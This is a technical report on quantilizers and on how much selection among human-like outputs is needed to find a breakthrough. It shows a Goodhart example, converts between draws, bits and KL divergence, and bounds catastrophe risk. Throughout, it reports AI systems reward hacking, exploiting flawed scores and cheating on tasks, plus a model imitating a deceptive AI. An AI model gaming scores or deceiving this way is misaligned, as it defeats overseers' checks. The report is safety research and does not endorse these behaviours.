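# How much selection it takes to find a breakthrough among human-like outputs, and whether that much is safe

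## What the question is

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that ranks the things a person might do in some situation by a score, then picks at random from near the top. A conventional optimizer would take whatever scores highest, however strange. The quantilizer is meant to be safer, because if people seldom cause catastrophes by acting as they usually do, light selection among their usual actions should seldom cause one either. But people hardly ever do anything extraordinary. If someone wants the system to prove a theorem that has defeated every mathematician, or to design a machine that no engineer has managed to build, the right output may be so rare among human-like outputs that finding it would require very heavy selection, which the design is meant to avoid.

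### Scores and what they leave out

The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot measure directly. A programmer who wants working software uses a test suite, which checks some of the requirements. A company that wants a chatbot to help its users uses a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number meant to predict how people would judge it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on how AI systems exploit flawed scores, borrows an idea from Wang and colleagues and treats this as compression of a complex aim into a simpler signal. One number can still rank the options for a particular task perfectly well, but compression causes harm when the score contains an error and the search is strong enough to find and exploit it.

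People usually call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular wording is, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

An everyday example is TripAdvisor, a travel site that ranks restaurants using customers' reviews. For most restaurants, the ranking is presumably a tolerable guide to the food. In 2017 Oobah Butler, a writer for Vice who had once earned money writing fake reviews, listed the London shed he lived in as an appointment-only restaurant. According to *How An Entirely Fake Restaurant Became London's Hottest Reservation* (Morris, 2017), friends posted invented reviews from different computers to get past the site's fraud detection. The photographs of the dishes showed bleach tablets, shaving foam and a fried egg against a human foot. The Shed at Dulwich started in last place, at number 18,149, and six months later it ranked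 first in London (*Fake restaurant becomes London's top-rated eatery*, AFP, 2017), although it had not yet served a meal.

The top-ranked restaurant in London that week did not exist, so a diner who insisted on it would have had nowhere to eat. If the other 999 restaurants in the top thousand were real, someone who picked from the thousand at random would have had a 99.9% chance of dinner, because they selected less strictly on the same flawed ranking.

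TripAdvisor objected that the stunt was not a real-world test, because only journalists have a reason to invent a restaurant and most fraudsters try to raise the rankings of real businesses. That may well be true of restaurants, and it matters because the safety of picking from near the top depends on how rare the bad entries are. The objection is less reassuring for automated search, where bad entries can appear without anyone having a motive to create them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, argues that a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies.

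Goodhart's law also has a mild form. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get a better team than one who drafts at random, but not as good a team as the players' heights would suggest, because height only partly predicts ability. This shortfall is predictable, so a statistician can in principle correct for it. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this with extremal Goodhart, where strong selection reaches options so unusual that the link between score and aim no longer holds. Weak selection may give no sign that such options exist, so a system can pass every test under weak selection and still fail under strong selection.

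Developers of large AI models see the same pattern in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how it usually develops. Early on, the answers that earn high reward really are better. Later the model starts producing kinds of output for which the reward is a poor guide, and the score comes to depend mostly on superficial features that normally accompany quality. The failure rarely looks like a collapse, because the answers still look good to the evaluator even though they do not do the job. Picking among finished outputs by a flawed score can also favour outputs that exploit its flaws, even without any training, and this report is about that kind of selection.

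*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is progress, but it doesn't limit how bad the result can be when the score is wrong in a way nobody has noticed. The quantilizer is an attempt to set such a limit.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Taylor's paper is listed in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, the papers from a workshop run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The workshop met in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016, according to *AAAI Workshop*, an entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp.

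Taylor wanted an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, the standard idealized agent in AI theory. A maximizer calculates how well each available action would do on average, as measured by a utility function, and takes the action with the highest average. The utility function is a proxy like any other. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market without accounting for whether it crashes the market.

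A quantilizer uses the same kind of score, along with a base distribution and a fraction, q. The base distribution is a range of possible outputs, each with a probability. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The system ranks the base distribution by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and draws at random from it, so that outputs that were more likely to begin with remain more likely. When q is 1, the system keeps everything and imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximizer. For values in between, MIRI describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

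Suppose a hospital wants to cut its electricity bill. The base distribution is the plans its engineers might propose, and the system draws 100 of them and estimates how much each would save per year. Most are ordinary, such as better insulation, new lamps or a different tariff. One plan would save the most by removing the backup generators, but it would kill patients in the next power cut. The proxy measures only savings, so this plan ranks first.

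A maximizer picks the deadly plan every time. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses at random among the ten plans with the highest savings, so it picks the deadly plan one time in ten. With a random choice from all 100 plans, the chance would be one in 100. Selection therefore makes the disaster ten times more likely, which is the largest increase possible for any plan when the system keeps a tenth of them. If the deadly plan had ranked eleventh or lower, the system would never have chosen it. In return, the hospital gets one of the ten highest-scoring plans, where a random draw would have given it a middling one.

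Taylor proved the general result that the expected harm from using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of drawing straight from the base distribution, and at most a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plan is the deadly one or what kind of harm to look for. *Embedded Agency* compares the situation to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine even if nobody has inspected the apples, but a determined search by a bad criterion might find the rotten one.

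The top tenth means a tenth of the probability, however many distinct plans that includes. If 30 of the 100 proposals are for new lamps, new lamps count 30 times. This matters for safety because a clever system cannot make a dangerous plan more likely to be drawn by thinking up a thousand small variations on it. Each variation is weighted by how often people would propose it. The same rule makes original plans unlikely to be drawn. A brilliant plan that one engineer in a million would think of has a weight of one in a million, so it will almost certainly not be among the 100.

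MIRI's announcement presents a quantilizer's low chance of choosing rare plans as an advantage. An AI system given the task of reducing cancer could succeed on paper by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A maximizer would adopt that strategy if it scored highest, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to, because a human-like base distribution gives the strategy very little probability.

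### What "human-like" can mean

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so if the engineers were reckless to begin with, a limit of ten times their risk is not reassuring. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted one would come from. People who discuss the idea often call the base distribution a "human-like prior", a phrase that can mean at least three different things.

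It can mean a set of recorded human actions, such as every plan the hospital's engineers have ever filed. Such a set is appealing because people have already done these things and lived with the results, so its safety is known. For the same reason, it contains nothing new. A proof that nobody has written has zero probability in an archive of written proofs, so no amount of selection from the archive will produce it.

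More often it means a model trained to predict what people would do. A large language model is roughly this before its developers train it further on any reward. It gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, including those nobody has ever written, so an undiscovered proof has some probability, though perhaps an extremely small one. But the model is an approximation, and it learned from fiction as well as factual records, so its predictions don't quite match what careful people do. Also, a model that predicted one particular engineer perfectly might give the same plan nearly every time, which would leave nothing to select from. The variety has to come from differences between people, from a person's own unpredictability, or from gaps in what the model has learned. Only the first two are human in any useful sense, and it may be hard to tell which of the three produced a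 very improbable output.

The third possibility is to prompt such a model to write as an expert would, for instance by opening the text like a paper by a leading specialist. This shifts probability towards the work of people who know the field, and may make a correct answer far more likely. It is less clear whether the result is still human-like in the sense that matters for safety. Nobody has a record of how this imagined expert behaves, and a prompt that elicits competent work may make both competent help and competent harm more likely.

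### Breakthroughs

In this report, a breakthrough is a correct design or proof that no one has yet produced. This definition deliberately excludes ideas that are merely surprising, as well as wrong proofs that would fool a referee, even if they score well. The base probability of a breakthrough is the chance that a single draw from the base distribution is a real solution. The harm probability is the chance that a single draw is catastrophic.

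The worry is that limited selection is safe because it stays near what humans do, and humans almost never produce a breakthrough. Suppose one draw in a billion from some base distribution is a breakthrough, and suppose the proxy is good enough to rank it first. A 0.1-quantilizer will return it about once in 100 million attempts. To get it reliably, someone would have to cut q to about one in a billion, where Taylor's result allows expected harm up to a billion times that of the base distribution. That guarantee is reassuring only to someone already sure that the harm probability is far below one in a billion. The safety margin, which is the most selection anyone can apply before the guarantee becomes too weak to accept, lies somewhere between these settings. *Embedded Agency* describes the temptation to keep increasing selection because performance seems to improve, while the risk grows until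 the system fails, possibly all at once.

The question is whether AI systems can make discoveries while keeping the protection that comes from staying close to what people do. A system trained hard against a score can move away from human-like outputs and may discover a great deal, but it would lose that protection.

There are three main answers. The pessimistic one is that breakthroughs are so rare among human-like outputs that any selection strong enough to find one would make the guarantee meaningless. A more hopeful answer is that the base distribution is badly chosen, and that a better one, still recognizably human, would make breakthroughs common enough to find with modest selection. The third is that the danger depends on how many of the outputs found at that level of selection are harmful, rather than on the amount of selection itself. Among candidate proofs of a theorem, hardly any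 might be harmful.

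## From base probability to samples, bits and KL divergence

People measure the search for a breakthrough in different units. Engineers who sample from language models count draws, writers on AI risk often count bits, and papers on training report KL divergence. The same search can look enormous in one unit and modest in another, so anyone who compares a breakthrough's rarity with a safety margin has to convert between them.

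The conversions are simplest with a perfect check, one that passes every real solution and nothing else. A program that verifies formal proofs comes close. Most proxies are much worse, and their errors change what a search finds, but assuming a perfect check shows how much selection is needed solely because solutions are rare.

### Draws

Let p be the base probability of a solution. One draw fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one solution is therefore

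1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, the chance that at least one of n draws is a solution depends almost entirely on the product np. The chance is 50% when np equals ln 2, which takes about 0.69/p draws. If one draw in a million is a solution, that is about 693,000 draws. A million draws give only a 63% chance, and a 99% chance takes 4.6 million.

Whether this is a lot depends on how long each draw takes. A computing cluster that produced and checked 1,000 outputs a second would reach even odds in 12 minutes if p were one in a million, eight days if it were one in a billion, and 22 years if it were one in a trillion. If each draw were a week-long laboratory experiment, reaching even odds would take 69 weeks even for a solution with a base probability of one in 100.

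The formula treats p as a known number, but nobody knows p for a breakthrough. Suppose a researcher thinks p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, because the theorem may have no proof that people could write. Putting the average, one in a million, into the formula gives the wrong answer, because the chance of success never rises above 50% however many draws the researcher makes.

### Fractions and bits

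A quantilizer's selection is set by q, the fraction it keeps, rather than by a number of draws. Suppose it ranks every solution at the top. If q is larger than p, solutions make up p/q of what it keeps, so it succeeds with probability s = p/q. If q is p or smaller, it always succeeds, and lowering q further doesn't help. When p is one in a million, a quantilizer finds a solution once in 1,000 runs if q is one in 1,000, and half the time if q is two in a million.

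Selection bits are log₂(1/q), the number of times someone would have to halve the base distribution to get down to the share q. Keeping one part in a million takes 19.9 halvings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a general measure of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It converts into bits the probability that, without any optimization, the outcome would have been at least as good as the one a process reached. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone who gets the second best of eight possible outcomes has achieved two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

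The 2012 forum post *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the definition doesn't specify what a "random try" is, and that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, which may have little to do with how good it is. The first objection matters more here, because the number of bits depends on both the solution and the base distribution. Yudkowsky remarked that shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The same play would surely need far fewer bits from a distribution of plays by working dramatists. *Measuring Optimization Power* makes a similar point about animals, that a solution that seems obvious to a person, and so counts as little optimisation, might be very hard for a chimpanzee to find.

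Bits also convert directly into draws. If someone knows the score that marks off the top share q and keeps drawing until an output reaches it, they need 1/q draws on average. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues at Google, 2025) studies this procedure under the name "rewind-and-repeat" and proves that it multiplies the probability of every qualifying output by 1/q and removes the rest. A quantilizer does exactly the same, so 20 bits of selection takes about a million draws.

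### KL divergence

Selection makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. The density ratio is an output's probability after selection divided by its probability before, so a ratio of 10 means that selection made the output ten times as likely. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the selecting system returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Developers monitor it when they adjust a language model because a small KL divergence from the original model suggests that the adjusted model has largely kept the original's abilities.

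Every output a quantilizer keeps has a density ratio of 1/q, so the average logarithm, which is the KL divergence, is ln(1/q). This is the number of selection bits expressed in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For example, a q of one in a million is 19.9 bits, or 13.8 nats.

Best-of-n spreads its selection less evenly. Rank the whole base distribution by score and let u be the share of it that scores below a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner is the slope of that curve, n·uⁿ⁻¹, and since the density before selection was 1, this is also the density ratio. It equals n at the very top of the ranking and falls towards zero at the bottom. Averaging its logarithm gives

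ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 1,000 draws this comes to 5.9 nats, against 6.9 for a quantilizer that keeps one part in 1,000.

Many papers have used this expression as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation treats the ranking as continuous, whereas a real model has a finite number of outputs and can produce the same one twice. If no single output has a probability above δ, the true KL divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the formula. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is far below 1, because n draws will then rarely include a repeat. The error grows without limit when n is so large that the top-scoring output has probably come up many times.

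Their simplest example is a choice between two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can at most double the better output's probability, from one half to one, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising. Another example, which looks more like the search for a breakthrough, has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. A few draws are enough to find the best of those four, so the KL divergence soon reaches about 1.4 nats. It stays near that level until n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear, then climbs towards 9.2 nats.

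Beirami and colleagues are mostly interested in values of n below 1,000, or about ten bits of selection. A common test is how often the selected output outscores a fresh draw from the original model, and they prove that for best-of-n this rate is at most n/(n + 1). Best-of-99 can win 99% of these comparisons, but if p is one in a million, it will find a solution only about once in 10,000 searches.

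### The least divergence that finds a solution

Some other method might reach the same success rate while staying closer to the base distribution. Suppose that a method of any kind raises the chance of a solution from p to s. Part of its KL divergence comes from moving probability from failures to solutions. The remainder comes from rearranging probability within each group, for instance by favouring short solutions over long ones. This remainder cannot be negative. It disappears if every solution becomes likelier by the same factor, s/p, and every failure changes by the same factor, (1 − s)/(1 − p). What is left is the minimum:

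s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

Best-of-n on a pass/fail test attains this minimum. Suppose someone makes n draws and returns the first that passes, or the first draw if none does. The test doesn't distinguish among solutions or among failures, so the relative probabilities within each group stay as they were in the base distribution. The KL divergence is therefore exactly the expression above, with s equal to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The choice between two equally likely outputs is the case where p is one half.

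| Base probability p | Selection bits when q = p | Quantilizer's KL divergence when q = p (nats) | Draws for even odds | Least KL divergence for even odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 6.6 | 4.6 | 69 | 1.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 13.3 | 9.2 | 6,931 | 3.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | 19.9 | 13.8 | 693,000 | 6.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | 29.9 | 20.7 | 693 million | 9.7 |
| 10⁻¹² (1 in a trillion) | 39.9 | 27.6 | 693 billion | 13.1 |

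Each extra factor of ten in rarity multiplies the draws by ten but adds only 3.3 bits, and about 1.2 nats to the last column. The last column is also less than half the quantilizer's value in every row, which makes best-of-n look as if it changes the distribution far less. Some of the difference arises because a quantilizer with q = p always succeeds, while the last column assumes a 50% chance of success. A higher chance requires more divergence. When p is one in a million, a 90% chance of a solution takes at least 12.1 nats, and the minimum approaches the quantilizer's 13.8 as success approaches certainty.

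But a quantilizer tuned to even odds of returning a solution, with q at two in a million, has a KL divergence of 13.1 nats, more than twice the minimum. The excess comes from what it returns when it fails. A pass/fail test treats all failures alike, so an unsuccessful best-of-n search returns an ordinary output from the base distribution. A quantilizer with a finer score returns an output from the narrow band just below the solutions, which it has also made 500,000 times likelier. Best-of-n loses its advantage if it uses the same fine score, since 693,000 draws then have a KL divergence of up to 12.4 nats. The lower divergence comes from the pass/fail test, whichever method uses it. The choice of test could matter a good deal if the proxy is flawed, because one would expect to find outputs that exploit the flaws among the highest-scoring failures.

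### What the average hides

The figures in the last column are also low even though some of the density ratios are very large. In a search with even odds of finding a one-in-a-million solution, half of the returned outputs are solutions, each 500,000 times likelier than before selection, and the other half are failures, each about half as likely as before. The average natural logarithm of the ratio is 6.2, the same as if every output had a ratio of 500. Treating 500 as the typical ratio would underestimate the ratio for solutions by a factor of 1,000.

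KL divergence is even more misleading for a shorter search. About 10,000 draws give a 1% chance of success and make each solution 10,000 times likelier, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has the same KL divergence from a fair coin, yet it makes no outcome more than 1.4 times likelier.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that keeps this information. Applied to selection, their coverage profile gives, for any number N, the share of the selected distribution's outputs that are at least N times likelier there than in the base distribution. It therefore shows how often the density ratio is very large, whereas KL divergence gives only the mean of the ratio's logarithm. In the even-odds search, the profile is one half for every N from 1 up to 500,000, and zero beyond that. For a quantilizer, it is 1 up to 1/q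 and zero beyond.

A limit on KL divergence partly restricts how often large ratios occur. Chen and colleagues prove that, for N above e (about 2.72), the profile at N is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln N − 1). With 6.2 nats, at most 51% of outputs can have a ratio of 500,000 or more, and in the even-odds search 50% do. They use a similar two-outcome example to show that this limit can't be made much tighter. So even a very strict KL limit of 0.1 nats would allow a system to return, once in 100 runs, something 10,000 times likelier than before. This is a serious weakness for rare disasters, because a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the largest density ratio, and limiting the average doesn't provide that guarantee.

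They use the profile to study how training prepares a language model for best-of-n. In that setting the first distribution consists of good answers and the second is the model, so a high profile means that many good answers are very rare in the model. They prove that if the profile at M is low, best-of-n with somewhat more than M draws will do nearly as well as the good answers themselves. If the profile is still high at twice the number of draws, best-of-n will fall well short on at least one task.

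In one experiment, they trained small models to find paths through graphs, with 90% of the examples from one class of graph and 10% from another. During training, the KL divergence from the example data kept falling, but the coverage profile eventually got worse because the model was fitting the common class at the expense of the rare one. When the models had many attempts at each problem, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did. The experiment is small and artificial, but its results are what we would expect from the mathematics.

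One of their theoretical cases applies to breakthroughs. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and the training data contain 100,000 examples. The event will probably be absent, and a model that copies the observed frequencies will give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the model covers all but one millionth of the data. Chen and colleagues reasonably treat this as a reason to prefer coverage, since the omission is negligible for most purposes, but someone who wants that particular event won't get it from any number of draws. Actual language models avoid exact zeros, but the probability they give to something nobody has done depends on how they generalize from their data, and human behaviour may not determine that probability.

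### Standard deviations

People sometimes express how exceptional an idea or a person is in standard deviations above the mean. If the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution, the number of standard deviations converts directly into bits. About one output in 3.5 million is at least five standard deviations above the mean, which is 22 bits. For ten standard deviations, it is about one in 10²³, or 77 bits. The number of bits grows roughly with the square of the distance from the mean, so going from five to ten more than triples it.

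The conversion from standard deviations to bits depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Under an exponential distribution, whose upper tail thins out much more slowly than a normal distribution's, an output ten standard deviations above the mean needs only 16 bits. Even odds of finding one take about 41,500 draws, whereas under a normal distribution they would take more draws than any computer will make. It is hard to tell from data on people which shape is right that far out. In a population of eight billion, the highest value of a normally distributed trait would be a little over six standard deviations above the mean, so an argument that starts from ten extends the curve well past the last observation.

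### What counts as one draw

A long output that depends on many correct choices can be very rare, because the probabilities of the choices multiply. Suppose a new machine depends on 20 design choices, and an engineer makes each of them correctly one time in ten, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are right is 10⁻²⁰, or about 66 bits. Someone who sampled complete designs would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ of them for an even chance of finding a correct one. At 1,000 designs a second, that would take about two billion years.

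If someone can test each choice before going on to the next, each choice takes ten draws on average, so the whole design takes about 200. The finished design is still just as improbable under the base distribution. Each choice adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for a total of 46 nats, which is the same 66 bits. The bits measure how far the result lies from what the engineer would normally produce, and they indicate how many draws the search takes only when each draw is a complete output.

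Beirami and colleagues prove a limit for systems that build a text in blocks and keep the best of n versions of each block. The total KL divergence is at most the average number of blocks times [ln n − (n − 1)/n]. With ten versions and 20 blocks, the limit is about 28 nats, although the system never compares more than ten versions at once.

A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore be mild or extreme, depending on what it selects among. Selecting among whole designs multiplies any design's probability by at most 10, while selecting separately at each of 20 choices can multiply the probability of some designs by 10²⁰.

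For the same reason, p is undefined until we specify what counts as one draw, which could be a single move, an idea, or a whole project with its dead ends and corrections. A mathematician is much less likely to write down the key step of a proof in the next five minutes than to find it during ten years of work. Longer units also include selection that people have already done. A researcher who tries 50 ideas and writes up the best one has already applied 5.6 bits of selection, so good ideas have a higher base probability in a distribution of finished papers than in a distribution of first thoughts. Taking p from one of these distributions and the safety margin from the other would be a mistake.

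Multiplying rarities also assumes that the choices are independent. Suppose one engineer in a million has mastered the field and makes each choice correctly 90% of the time. That engineer gets all 20 right about one time in eight. The base probability of the whole design is then about one in eight million, or 23 bits, instead of the 66 bits that assuming independence gives. Someone who understands one part of a problem is more likely to understand the next, so multiplying average success rates could greatly exaggerate the rarity of a breakthrough.

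Using the probability of an output's exact wording creates a similar exaggeration. If a proof contained 1,000 words and each had one equally natural substitute, any particular version would be 1,000 bits rarer than the proof in any wording. The base probability has to include every version that would count as a solution. *Measuring Optimization Power* does this by counting all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

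### Selection as a short message

A contributor to an online AI alignment forum has argued that a quantilizer is essentially an older idea, a perfect optimizer whose output can be only n bits long. According to this argument, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as that optimizer on any goal.

One half shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ messages of n bits or fewer. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that fits into n bits has a base probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some constant c. A quantilizer that keeps only the top 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the base distribution keeps nothing worse than this strategy, so it does at least as well with c extra bits of selection.

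The other half shows that the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A fixed program can generate a long, reproducible list of random draws from the base distribution. Strategies from the top 2⁻ⁿ turn up about once in every 2ⁿ entries, so the first 10 × 2ⁿ entries will almost certainly include one. The optimizer can specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes a little over n + 3 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the program.

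The contributor concluded that quantilizers were a failure because researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally dissatisfied with that approach. The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. Its first half depends on a base distribution that gives more probability to whatever a short computer program can specify, and a human-like distribution does not do that. Some very short programs produce behaviour that no person would show, so an optimizer free to choose any such program could do things that a human-like quantilizer would almost never do.

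The phrase "about as well" also leaves out constants that matter at this scale. The program that generates the list might take hundreds of bits to specify, while selecting a one-in-a-million solution takes only 20. The comparison works much better if both sides already have the list and it consists of human-like plans. The n-bit optimizer then does best-of-2ⁿ sampling, which makes no plan more than 2ⁿ times likelier than before. Finding a one-in-a-million solution this way amounts to letting an optimizer choose one entry from a list of about a million plans that people might have written. A one-in-a-trillion solution takes a list of about a trillion, and the optimizer can specify its choice in about 40 bits, the size of five typed characters.

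## How much selection the proposed safeguards allow

Taylor's limit on expected harm depends on the fact that a quantilizer never makes an output more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. We can use this to work out the smallest q that keeps the risk of catastrophe below a chosen level, and then check whether that q allows enough selection to find a breakthrough.

### The guarantee

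Let D(x) be the probability of an output x in the base distribution, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(x) the harm it would do, which can be any number from zero upwards. Since Q(x) is at most D(x)/q,

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(x)c(x)

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from a single draw from the base distribution. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is. For catastrophes, let c be 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Expected harm is then the probability of a catastrophe, which is at most e/q.

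A quantilizer also gets the highest average score possible under this limit. If no output can be made more than 1/q times likelier, the best method is to raise the top-scoring output to its ceiling of D(x)/q, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer, because it covers exactly the top share q of the base distribution. Best-of-n with n = 1/q has the same ceiling, but its picks rank lower. On average, the best of ten draws outranks 90.9% of the base distribution, while a 0.1-quantilizer's choice outranks 95%.

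No other method can guarantee less harm if it makes some output more than 1/q times likelier. If it makes one output 1,000 times likelier, all the hidden harm might lie in that output, making the expected harm 1,000 times that of the base distribution. Carey (2019) gives full proofs in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* and applies them to methods that mix imitation with optimization. Some of these add a bonus for human-likeness to the score, then take the output with the highest total. If outputs vary continuously, any single output has a base probability of zero, so the density ratio is infinite and there is no limit on the harm.

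### What the guarantee assumes

Carey treats an output's true value as its proxy score plus a hidden part, which covers everything the score leaves out. Carey assumes that a good teacher may omit something from the instructions but will still show it in demonstrations, so in the base distribution the hidden part lowers true value by at most a small amount, k, on average. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q.

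Hidden benefits weaken this guarantee. Suppose nine plans in ten have an unnoticed benefit of 1, and the tenth has an unnoticed loss of 9. These hidden effects average zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the harmful plans are also the top-scoring tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 9 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be as large as c, the guarantee worsens by c(1 − q)/q; if they have no limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. When hidden losses have a known limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

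This may be a common situation. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. People's small decisions might have large remote effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel out, and selection could keep the bad effects while losing the good ones. The limit on the probability of catastrophe still holds, because an output is either catastrophic or not, and neither counts as a negative cost. But e then has to include remote catastrophes as well as obvious ones, which makes it harder to argue that e is tiny.

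The guarantee also covers only a single choice. Suppose a system makes two decisions and keeps the top eighth of the options each time. It can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely, whereas selecting once from the top eighth of pairs could make it only eight times as likely. If the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the other, the total expected harm still stays within eight times that of the base distribution, but it can exceed that limit when the harm depends on the combination. In an example from an online AI alignment forum, an AI decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution is a coin flip. Unknown to its designers, another computer records the decisions as zeros and ones and runs the record as a program after a million minutes. Selection can at most double the probability of any one decision, yet the sequence could form a dangerous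 program that coin flips would practically never produce.

Finally, e has to be small before any selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers prompting a language model to write as a good person, but concedes that the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good. With stronger selection, it might even imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. One commenter argued that the statistical trade-off between selection and safety is fairly unimportant, because the larger danger is a base distribution that was never safe. That may well be right for a model trained on the whole internet, and no choice of q would make an unsafe base distribution safe.

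### From the guarantee to a safety margin

Suppose someone will tolerate a probability d of catastrophe each time the system runs. The guarantee limits that probability to e/q, so q must be at least e/d. If the proxy ranks every solution at the top, the system succeeds with probability s = p/q, so q must equal p/s. Both can be true only if p/s is at least e/d, which means that

e/p ≤ d/s

This condition is derived here from Taylor's theorem. Suppose, for example, that p is one in a billion, and that someone wants a 50% chance of success with at most a 1% chance of catastrophe. Then q is two in a billion, and e can be at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion. Of every 100 outputs that the quantilizer keeps, weighted by probability, 50 are solutions and at most one can be catastrophic.

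The condition depends on p only through the ratio e/p. Whether the guarantee allows someone to search for a breakthrough therefore depends on how many catastrophic outputs there are for each solution, not on how rare the breakthrough is.

| Base probability p | Harm probability e | Catastrophic outputs per solution (e/p) | Highest success rate the guarantee allows if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
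| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.02 | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 0.001 | 100% |

A solution that people produce once in 100 attempts can be harder to obtain safely than one they produce once in a trillion.

Selecting more weakly and trying more often doesn't avoid the condition. If someone acts on every output until one is a solution, they need q/p attempts on average, each with up to an e/q chance of catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is up to e/p, whatever q they choose. They would do better to check each output before acting on it, which is easy for a formal proof but much harder for a plan whose effects only appear afterwards.

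The condition assumes the worst case, in which every catastrophic output ranks high enough for the quantilizer to keep it. If only a tenth of them do, ten times as many are tolerable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains an earlier result of this kind, about an agent that receives false reward readings in some states. The agent picks at random from all the states with an observed reward above a threshold. Its worst-case performance depends on the share of those states that are corrupt, so it does well if genuine high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

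It would be hard to show by sampling that e is small enough. If the harm probability is e, the chance that N draws are all harmless is (1 − e)ᴺ, so a long run without a catastrophe is evidence that e is low. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses this reasoning to certify a controller for a simulated robot. In the example above, it would take about 230 billion draws without a catastrophic output to be 99% confident that e is below one in 50 billion. About 230 of those draws would be solutions, so the search would produce a breakthrough long before there was enough evidence that searching was safe. Anyone who relies on such a small e needs some other argument, for instance that a file containing a mathematical proof can do very little damage.

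### What a KL limit allows

Developers who train a language model against a score often limit its KL divergence from the original model, rather than the largest density ratio between the two models. The formula for the smallest KL divergence needed to find a solution also shows how much risk of catastrophe such a limit allows.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about mathematics, uses the same formula to calculate how far a model must move to reach a given chance of a correct answer. Suppose instead that selection raises the probability of catastrophe from e to h. With a KL limit of K, the formula gives

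h ln(h/e) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − e)) ≤ K

The terms h ln h and (1 − h) ln(1 − h) never add up to less than −ln 2, and the term containing ln(1 − e) only adds to the left side. Dropping that term and rearranging the rest gives

h ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/e)

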